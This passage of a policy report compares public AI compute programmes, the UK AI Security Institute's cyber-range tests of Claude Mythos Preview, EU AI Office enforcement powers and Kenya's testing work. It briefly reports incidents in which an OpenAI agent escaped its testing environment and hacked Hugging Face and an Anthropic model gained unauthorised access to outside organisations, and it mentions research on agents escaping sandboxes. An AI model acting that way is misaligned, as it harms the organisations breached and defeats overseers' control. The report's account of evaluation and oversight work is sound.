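In a companion study, the consultancy Technopolis tried to measure demand more directly. It estimated current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The first figure is very hard to believe if it refers to actual use in Britain, because it equals about 4 million H100s running non-stop, roughly twice all the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025.

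The estimate that British demand is 33 billion GPU-hours is also hard to reconcile with another Technopolis estimate, that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent would be about 5 billion GPU-hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply. The 15% may instead apply only to the people who answered the survey. The survey invitation, techUK's *Call for input*, was open to anyone who used or expected to use high-performance computing for AI in Britain, and Technopolis thought that users of national machines were probably over-represented.

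In the survey, almost half of users got their compute from local or private clusters, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Academics therefore seem to do most of their computing outside national facilities, even in a country with one of the world's most powerful public AI machines.

Isambard-AI, part of the AIRR, fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, only because others built bigger ones. A House of Lords committee has since opened an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing infrastructure, given its electricity prices and slow grid connections (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

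#### How much of it goes to safety

AI safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. The 2023 grant terms, in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, include support for "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". They also list the government's AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, among the public bodies the machine would serve.

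The institute still has a privileged position. Slides from a *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) list it among the bodies with a claim on Isambard's capacity, and DSIT promised it guaranteed, dedicated compute in its roadmap. Isambard's engineers had to plan for this from the start because the machine has to meet the institute's security requirements while staying open to ordinary academics, as they explain in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024).

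University safety researchers have a weaker claim. The six priority areas of the 2026 open access call were scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials science, medical research and quantum technology, and fit with these areas was one of the scoring criteria. A team working on interpretability could have presented its work as "novel algorithms and software tools", which were eligible under scientific discovery, but it would have competed with drug design and fusion projects that suited the criteria better.

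Gateway suits safety work better because UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions or detect bias. Most British safety groups outside government can probably realistically hope for an award of 10,000 GPU-hours.

Nobody seems to have counted the safety projects. The government paid London Economics about £265,000 to evaluate the AIRR against several aims, including "safer AI", according to a notice on its procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). Salmon's account of the results covers innovation, skills and partnerships but gives no figure for safety.

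### America's pooled resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computing time, datasets and models from federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, which grew out of a task force that Congress ordered in 2020. The task force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* argued that the resources for AI research were often out of reach for people outside large technology companies and rich universities.

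The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023) listed auditing, testing and evaluation, and AI safety among the areas that wider access could help. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NSF instead started with a pilot in January 2024 that relied heavily on donated resources. It made safe and trustworthy AI a priority of its first call for projects. The first goals on NSF's current list are faster discovery and a larger AI workforce.

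NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every American state since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. This is hard to compare with the AIRR's 414 projects because NAIRR awards have no typical number of GPU-hours. An award might be hours on a particular supercomputer, cloud credits or use of a model.

For safety researchers, access to models may matter more than computing time. Government Technology, an American trade publication, reports that Anthropic offers its models to research teams through NAIRR. A British team with a million hours on Isambard-AI would still have to pay for access to Claude or find another scheme that provides it.

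Government Technology also found that many researchers don't know what NAIRR offers or which resource to try first. That probably favours universities whose staff already know how to run supercomputers, which tend to be the richer ones. So although NAIRR is free, it could leave much of the gap within American academia in place.

According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary of the proposal, the planned users were people based in the United States or affiliated with American organisations. That could include a researcher abroad who holds a post at an American organisation, but not a group in Nairobi or São Paulo with no American affiliation.

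### Europe, Canada and India

By October 2025, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, had chosen 19 "AI Factories", which offer access to a supercomputer and technical help. The partnership's largest machine, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI has. Small companies can apply for up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast lane and for more through a larger call, while scientists apply through separate calls. Both groups get the computing time free. Applicants' organisations must be in an EU member state or in a country associated with the EU programme that pays for the machine.

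Canada announced up to C$2 billion for AI compute in December 2024. Its academics mostly use national clusters run by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which are free to faculty at Canadian institutions and to their teams. Large shares of the clusters go to the winners of an annual competition. Small and medium companies have a separate fund, which pays up to two thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud computing, or half if the provider is foreign. Grants range from C$100,000 to C$5 million.

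India subsidises the rental of chips from private data centre companies. Users choose what they need on a government portal, and the IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 GPUs, at an average price to users of ₹65 (about US$0.75) an hour. Students, academics, start-ups and public bodies in India can apply.

The biggest known Indian award shows that the programme gives priority to building domestic models. In 2025 the government promised Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total available in Britain's 2026 open access call. The programme has also funded much smaller projects on safe and trusted AI, including eight selected in 2024 on subjects such as bias and making models forget data.

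The table compares the five programmes. The figures for Europe, Canada and India are from 2025, and all three programmes have been expanding since.

| | Capacity | Cost to the user | How to apply | Typical award | Who may use it | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AIRR | 5,448 Nvidia chips, plus Zenith | Free to academics; firms share project costs | Online proposal; staff or peer review | 10,000 GPU-hours (Gateway) | Projects carried out in the UK | Dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, size unknown |
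| US: NAIRR | A pool with no single total | Free | Proposal for a particular resource | Varies by resource | People in the US or affiliated with a US organisation | A founding aim; share unknown |
| EU: AI Factories | 19 sites; about 24,000 chips in the largest machine | Free to scientists and small firms | Calls run by EuroHPC | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours (fast lane) | Organisations in the EU and associated countries | Unknown |
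| Canada | National clusters, now expanding | Free to academics; firms pay at least a third | Annual competition; separate fund for firms | C$100,000 to C$5 million (firms) | Canadian institutions and firms | Unknown |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs | ₹65 an hour on average | Government portal | Varies widely | Researchers, students, firms and public bodies in India | Unknown |

### What an award would let a safety team do

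In the main training step of their experiment, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 164,470 invented documents. Repeating that step would take about 37 GPU-hours on an H100 and cost about $110 to rent, assuming one pass through documents that average 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the roughly 164 million tokens takes 6 × 27 billion × 164 million calculations, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁹. An H100 working at a fifth of its peak speed does about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations an hour.

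| Programme and award | GPU-hours | Market value at $3 an hour | What the team pays | Passes it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR, Gateway | 10,000 | $30,000 | Nothing, if academic | 270 |
| AIRR, largest open access award | 1.4 million | $4.2 million | Nothing, if academic | about 38,000 |
| EU, fast lane | 50,000 | $150,000 | Nothing, if a small firm | about 1,350 |
| Canada, smallest grant to a firm (Canadian provider) | about 36,000 | $108,000 | A third, about $36,000 | about 970 |
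| India, 10,000 hours at the average price | 10,000 | $30,000 | About $7,500 | 270 |
| NAIRR | Varies | Varies | Nothing | Varies |

A real project would use far more than one pass, because researchers try different settings, make mistakes and have to test the finished model. The Indian price is also an average across many kinds of chip, and an H100 costs more. The smallest British award would still cover this kind of experiment many times over.

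Other safety work uses up an award faster. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model from scratch in 18 days on four older A100 chips. That took about 1,700 GPU-hours, so a Gateway award would cover five such models. A large open-weight model might need eight GPUs just to run. Running 1,000 hour-long agent tasks on it one after another would use 8,000 GPU-hours, though running many at once would use far fewer.

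None of these awards provides enough compute to train a frontier model. A developer that runs 100,000 chips for three months uses about 216 million GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI would need four and a half years to supply. Even with generous government support, academics who want to know how a behaviour emerges in the largest training runs will have to rely on developers for evidence.

A lack of compute should therefore seldom stop a university team from fine-tuning or small-scale training in a country with a working public programme. Shortages still happen, as Heidari and colleagues found at Mila, and a long queue in a busy month can stop a project just as a high price can. But a team with a Gateway award is more likely to run out of money for salaries, or to need a closed model that the award can't pay for.

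### Residence rules and the gap between countries

Public computers seem to make AI research less concentrated within a country by helping universities compete with companies. The 414 British projects suggest this, although nobody has shown how many of them would have gone ahead on other machines. The effect on concentration between countries is more mixed.

The British, European, Canadian and Indian programmes give researchers in those places some of the computing power that American companies have in abundance. NAIRR, the US programme, widens the gap between countries because it helps researchers in the country that already has the most chips. Researchers in countries with no large programme gain nothing directly from any of the five.

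*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guidance, requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an early call for university researchers, required applicants to stay in the UK for the length of the project, so eligibility depended on location rather than nationality.

Residence rules like these can even widen the gap by giving good researchers another reason to move. If the Kenyan postdoc went to Bristol partly for Isambard-AI, the rules helped shift research output from Kenya to Britain.

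Foreign researchers can get some access through local partners. UKRI's guidance for Gateway allows international collaboration, subject to checks on the partners, so a team abroad might benefit from a project that a British organisation leads. In Canada, a faculty member can sponsor an outside collaborator's account on the national clusters. Both routes require knowing a suitable local partner, who has the final say over the project.

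Britain and Canada signed an agreement in January 2024 to look for ways to share AI compute, and DSIT's 2025 roadmap included a plan to work with "like-minded countries" on access to research infrastructure. But the AIRR guidance of June 2026 still limited projects to Britain.

Europe has gone much further in sharing computers between countries. Eleven countries, including Norway, Switzerland and Iceland from outside the EU, share the Finnish supercomputer LUMI with EuroHPC, and each can give its own researchers time on it. A researcher in Oslo can therefore use thousands of GPUs in Finland. Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024, and in 2025 EuroHPC chose it to host an "antenna", a local centre that connects users to an AI Factory elsewhere. Sharing machines can narrow the gap in access between countries, even if each country reserves its share for its own residents.

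Sharing in Europe, however, depends on membership and funding. The countries that share LUMI helped pay for it, and nearly all are rich. None of the five programmes has a permanent way for a safety researcher in a country such as Ghana or Peru to get access without a partner in a member country.

Governments have a reason to favour researchers in their own countries, since their taxpayers fund the machines and expect the benefits. That reason is weaker for safety research than for drug design, because a British ministry benefits when a researcher finds and publishes a flaw in a widely used model, wherever the researcher lives. An exception for safety researchers abroad would also take little computing time. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum is about 480,000 GPU-hours, enough for 47 awards the size of Gateway's. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, already chooses the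 users of its cluster by research topic.

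## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Free computing time doesn't give a researcher access to a closed model. Britain and the European Union have each set up a public body that tries to get such access. The UK's AI Security Institute asks to test developers' models, but developers can refuse. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026, but it has struggled to hire people with the skills to use that access.

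### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team from earlier that year. In February 2025, Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. In July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, oversees it.

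The move puts the institute close to the centre of government. But it has no legal powers of its own, so a future prime minister could shrink or redirect it about as easily as the last two renamed and moved it.

The institute's current yearly budget is hard to determine. An April 2026 article in The Decoder, *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, still gives the £100 million that the institute's forerunner received in 2023.

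Funding seems to have mattered mostly because it lets the institute pay more than standard rates, and the institute has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Decoder attributes the institute's quick access to the industry to those hires and to the safety tests it had already run.

According to the same article, the institute had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. Most of its testing has therefore probably been on models that anyone with an account could have tested. Tests before launch matter more because the developer can still change the model. In one case the institute reportedly found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

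The institute also gives away its Inspect software, which companies, other governments and academics can use to run standardised tests. A small team abroad can use Inspect instead of building its own tools, but it still needs access to a model.

By February 2026 the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. No British law obliges either company to honour these agreements, so the institute depends on its tests being useful to the developers. Specialists may find faults that the company missed, as in the biology case. An outside result is also more believable than a company's description of its own product. That mattered for Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model at the time. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments disagreed about the model but thought they needed independent verification. It adds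 that the institute had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier models.

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access to models also has a reason not to annoy them. A developer that disliked a report could delay or refuse access to its next model.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The AI Security Institute had early access and published its results within a week in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

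The researchers used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests one skill, at a level from beginner to expert. In cyber ranges, the model has to carry out a whole attack, step by step, on a simulated network. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

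Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished all 32 steps on the range in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished them all. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs raise its average. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total, and its seven failed runs averaged only about 18 steps, little further than Opus 4.6 typically got. The main advance was that Mythos Preview sometimes finished. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would do so, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

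The institute acknowledged that the range had no defenders responding to the attack and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The researchers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. The researchers didn't take this as proof that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

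The token budget also affected the result. The institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the researchers expected it to improve further with more tokens. A tester limited to a tenth as many tokens would have concluded that the model was less dangerous. That tester would need more access to the model rather than more chips, and the developer can sell, give away or ration that access.

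In May the institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. Completing "Cooling Tower" is firmer evidence of progress, since no model had done so before. The institute had already planned to build ranges with active defences, because undefended ones would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

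Most of this work needed only black-box access, without refusals getting in the way, and an invitation to use a model that was closed to the public. The invitation was harder to get. The two tests also provide little evidence of how the institute would handle an unwelcome result, because Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview as unusually dangerous and the institute largely agreed. A report that a model was less safe than its developer claimed would test the institute's independence much better.

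### Nvidia's pledge of compute

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers compute worth $250 million over five years for research on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's statement, reports that most of the compute is for the wider British research community. A smaller part goes to BOLD (a laboratory led by Oxford), SOFAIR (led by University College London) and Imperial College London.

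Imperial will work on safety engineering and robotics. The other two laboratories have broader aims. BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work with people, and SOFAIR explores new open-source designs for AI. Nvidia says the compute is for safety and security research, but at laboratories like these it may be hard to distinguish work that makes AI systems safer from work that simply makes them better.

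Nvidia doesn't name the institute among the pledge's recipients, although an Austrian news report, trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), states in its summary that the pledge supports the institute. The institute might still benefit as part of the wider community or from the universities' findings.

*Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) explains that the pledge is for access to computers in Britain, not cash, and that Nvidia had signed no contracts when it made the announcement. Nvidia still had to settle the technical design, agree commercial terms and choose the cloud companies, which will come from its own network of British partners and use its chips. The $250 million is therefore Nvidia's valuation of its gift, and the cost to Nvidia could be lower.

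At $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy about 17 million GPU-hours a year, enough to run 1,900 chips non-stop. That is about a third of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and twice what the British government offered in its large 2026 call for university projects. If the partners charge $6 an hour for newer chips, researchers will get half as many hours, though on faster machines. Either way it is a lot of compute for safety research, and researchers don't have to compete for it with drug design and fusion projects, as they do in the government's call.

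Five days earlier, Nvidia had promised $1 billion over five years to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers. Britain got slightly more per person, all of it for safety and security, but the pledges did not narrow the gap in total compute between the two countries.

#### Dependence on a chip supplier

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the London newspaper City AM that researchers who rely on one company's tools might produce "benchmarks that reflect that stack", meaning tests that suit Nvidia's combination of chips and software. He said the institute and the government should insist on open publication and link the research to Britain's own evaluation plans, so that Britain decides what counts as a safe agent (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*).

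Bandyopadhyay's worry has a concrete basis. According to Dina, the researchers will use Nvidia's software for running agents, OpenShell, and its reference design, Sentry. A finding that an agent can't escape from OpenShell may not hold for other software, while an escape would reveal a fault in the sponsor's product. Nvidia also earns more when companies use more agents, so it gains if researchers judge agents to be safe, whatever the intentions behind the pledge.

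Safety researchers nonetheless depend less on Nvidia than on model developers. A team can, with some effort, move most experiments on open-weight models to another supplier's chips, but a researcher studying Claude can't replace Anthropic. Britain already has one alternative to Nvidia in Zenith, which uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Researchers could repeat a few tests there to check whether their results depend on Nvidia's software.

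The larger risk is probably that universities come to rely on the gift. A laboratory that plans five years of experiments around free compute has few alternatives if Nvidia changes the terms in the second year, and AIRR awards last a year at most.

### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024. One of its main jobs is to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Those developing the most advanced models must tell the Commission when they know they are doing so, and must assess and reduce the models' large-scale risks. Most of these developers signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this.

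For the first year, the Commission could not enforce those duties. It gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The table shows what the Office can now do and what it is known to have done by early December 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Known use |
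|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Requests to more than 30 developers from August 2026 |
| Model access | Evaluate a model, or commission outside experts to do so | None known |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk | None known |
| Market restrictions | Have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None known, though a spokesman has raised the possibility |
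| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a developer's turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the EU's powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

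The EU AI Office's power to evaluate models goes well beyond what the UK AI Security Institute can require. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. In principle, it could send experts to do the white-box work that outside evaluators have had to negotiate for.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes regular technical discussions with developers as the Office's first choice, with formal powers to be used if those fall short. A cooperative developer might notice little change from the year before.

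#### The first requests

Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the Office had used only the mildest of them, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their duties on large-scale risk. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative.

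Some of the requests covered safety, and others covered copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the copyright and transparency requests were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. Legal powers make the clearest difference here, because a voluntary scheme provides the most information about developers that choose to join, and those may have the least to hide.

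Some of the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells reporting by the broadcaster Euronews, states that the Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

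In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, saying publicly that AI companies needed to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that a recall is the strongest measure in the Act and that the Commission had not previously mentioned it over specific incidents.

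The Act may not apply to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Most of a developer's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, made this point about Mythos Preview in April, when EU authorities had no access to the model. She said a public release in Europe would have brought binding obligations.

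One reply to Caroli is that EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Using an unreleased model to write the code for European products might well qualify. The duty to notify the Commission during development also shows that the law was meant to cover more than finished products. But if the narrower reading is adopted, the Office's powers will often begin after the period when outside testing is most useful.

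### Pay and hiring in Brussels

A right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know what to look for. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff in total, including a safety unit. The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 technical staff, a figure that excludes its other employees.

The Decoder reports that the EU AI Office still had major difficulty hiring in autumn 2025 and that important leadership posts were empty. Andras Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, blamed fixed pay scales that made it hard to attract people from private companies. Recruitment could also take months, and candidates took other jobs while they waited. Machine-learning engineers who could test a frontier model have plenty of other offers, so the best of them are probably the first to drop out when hiring is slow.

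These problems may have eased. The Commission says it built the structures and skills it needed for August 2026, and Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Office can also commission evaluations from outside firms, which aren't bound by its pay scales. It would still need enough expertise to choose the right firm, set the questions and recognise a poor answer.

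Evaluators' ties to developers are another complication. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models well, and some of them also test models under agreements with the developers. An evaluator that investigates OpenAI for the AI Office may later want OpenAI's cooperation for its own research.

### What made the difference

As of spring 2026, the British institute had tested Mythos Preview, but no EU authority was known to have done so. The Decoder attributes this to Europe's lack of a counterpart with comparable technical ability. It argues that overregulation had little to do with it, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and was willing to cooperate.

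Another explanation that also fits the facts is that companies may prefer to work with the British institute because it has no power over them, even if both bodies are equally skilled. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute risks, at worst, an unflattering report, while sharing it with the AI Office gives evidence to a body that can fine the developer. Most developers' willingness to sign the code counts against this explanation, though signing a code is a smaller step than handing over a model.

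This episode is not enough to judge how much legal powers matter, because the Office's powers had not yet taken effect. A fair test would come the next time a developer withholds a frontier model from general release. If the Office demanded access and got it, Europe would have obtained through legal powers what it had not obtained through its relations with developers.

Skilled staff seem to be the most important input for both bodies. The British institute had them early, and they brought contacts and credibility as well as the ability to run tests. The Office has a large headcount and strong powers, but it was short of specialists who could have made it an attractive partner before August 2026. It would also need those specialists to interpret whatever it can now demand. Money matters mainly for pay, so a bigger budget would have helped the Office little if the rules stopped it from offering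 higher salaries.

Compute seems to have mattered least in getting access to models. No developer is known to have given the British institute a model because of the institute's share of Isambard-AI. Compute matters more once a tester has access, as the token budget in the Mythos test shows. Researchers at the institute and at the universities that will use Nvidia's gift also need chips for white-box experiments on open-weight models.

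Good relations with developers can get a tester access to a model before release, when the developer can still act on the findings, but only at companies that want to cooperate. Britain published a test of Mythos Preview within a week of its announcement, which the EU could not have done. Legal powers also work on reluctant companies, though more slowly and perhaps only after release. The EU made more than 30 developers answer its questions, and Britain had no way to compel that many.

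### Whether Britain is a special case

The British institute became a leading tester for about £100 million, but Britain had advantages that few other countries share, so a country such as Canada or Japan might not be able to do the same for that amount.

Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, has its headquarters in London. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes Britain as home to no major AI developer, which is true only if DeepMind is excluded because its owner is American. Many people in London have worked on frontier models at DeepMind, and the UK AI Security Institute has hired some of them. An institute in Ottawa or Nairobi would have to persuade such people to move.

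Britain is also unusually close to the United States. NVIDIA's *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'* quotes Starmer on the largest technology agreement the two countries had ever made, which he linked to using AI for the security of both. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* mentions that Britain, like the United States, declined to sign a pledge on inclusive and sustainable AI at a 2025 summit in Paris. American companies might reasonably expect fewer political surprises from Britain than from the EU. The institute's work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also helps, since few developers would want to give a powerful hacking model to a body with no experience of protecting secret information.

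But none of these advantages was enough by itself. DeepMind's presence gives Britain no legal power over Anthropic or OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco and both signed agreements with the institute. Canada, Japan and Australia are also close American allies, yet none is publicly known to have tested an unreleased frontier model on its own. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos in April but could not test it. Besides its location, the British institute had a team that could do useful work for developers. Britain chose to pay above its normal rates and open an office in San Francisco, and other rich countries could do both.

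The reply is more convincing about hiring than about timing. The institute started in 2023, when developers had few outside testers to choose from, and it could build up results that made each later test more informative. A newcomer would have to offer something the British and American institutes don't already provide. It might test how well a model's safeguards hold up in Japanese or Hindi, or how the model behaves in a country's own public services. Developers also have limited patience for outside testing in the weeks before a launch, so the tenth institute to ask will probably get less access than the first, however good its staff.

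## Kenya and the joint tests of the international network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state institutes that test AI. Kenya's institute has no known computing power of its own and no frontier developer nearby, but its staff can judge whether a model behaves safely in Swahili, which few testers in London or San Francisco can do. The Network's three published joint tests are good evidence of what such knowledge adds and how much influence it brings.

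### The Network

The Network's ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

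In early 2026 the members published a list of agreed principles. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should state what a test is for and make it repeatable. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide for outside evaluators (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on an American guide from NIST. It deals mostly with automatically graded tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, although the members' joint tests had included both.

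### Kenya's institute and African compute

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the Network's launch, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports. President William Ruto had appointed him eight months earlier.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) gives the fullest account of the Kenyan institute's work. They describe a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but they found no record of dedicated compute. The institute's budget is unknown. The reports on the second and third joint tests both credit the same four Kenyans, while each credits about 12 people from Singapore.

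Kenya has since looked for partners. In September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, days after the company named Kenya in a threat report (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The declaration might eventually help Kenyan researchers get access to models, but it is only a framework for cooperation, not a testing agreement like Britain's. That month, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya would lead a wider African effort, after talks between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

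#### Where the compute figures come from

The widely quoted figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the compute it needs comes from a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) by the founders of two African AI organisations (Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*). Adan and colleagues, for example, credit it to the UNDP itself. Tsado and Lee looked at how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the network Lee founded, got their computing power. About 1% had GPUs in their offices and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

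The 5% figure therefore describes Zindi's members in 2024 or earlier. Many people on such a platform are probably still learning, so full-time researchers may be better off. The post also seems to overstate the price of compute. It equates $1,000 a month with about two hours a day on an old A100 chip, or roughly $17 an hour. At $3 an hour, about the price of a newer H100 in 2025, the same money would buy 11 hours a day. Tsado and Lee may have used the price of a machine with several chips.

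Two other commonly cited figures need care. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* puts Africa's share of the world's GPU capacity at under 1%. The source of this number is unclear, though it is consistent with the 2023 cloud census, which found GPUs in only one African country. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile phone industry association GSMA, reports that a GPU costs 75% of GDP per person in Kenya. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so that GPU costs about $1,500 and is probably a consumer card. GSMA prices Nvidia's most powerful chips at up to $40,000, about 20 times Kenya's GDP per person.

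More chips alone would not solve the problem. Tsado and Miller (2025) warn that new African data centres could sit empty without reliable power, affordable GPUs, useful datasets and enough customers.

#### What researchers can draw on

Grace Chege, then a junior researcher at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme in Nairobi, described two constraints at a webinar in February 2025 (Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025)). One was a lack of GPUs, cloud access, electricity and funding. The other was dependence on foreign companies, which decide which parts of a model to release and to whom. Enough money would let Kenya overcome the first constraint but not the second, which Chege expected governments to worsen by withholding information about advanced models for national security reasons.

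African teams have done useful evaluations with very little compute. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 GPU-hours, worth about $60 at $3 an hour, to study how much recorded speech a model needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The IrokoBench project, which tested models in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term grants and credit schemes. Its researchers could publish freely, but they had no secure way to repeat the tests on new models.

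Only three of the 12 projects tested safety across languages, and two of those were the Network's joint tests. Documented African work on multilingual safety testing therefore depends heavily on Kenya's membership in the Network.

### The 2024 pilot

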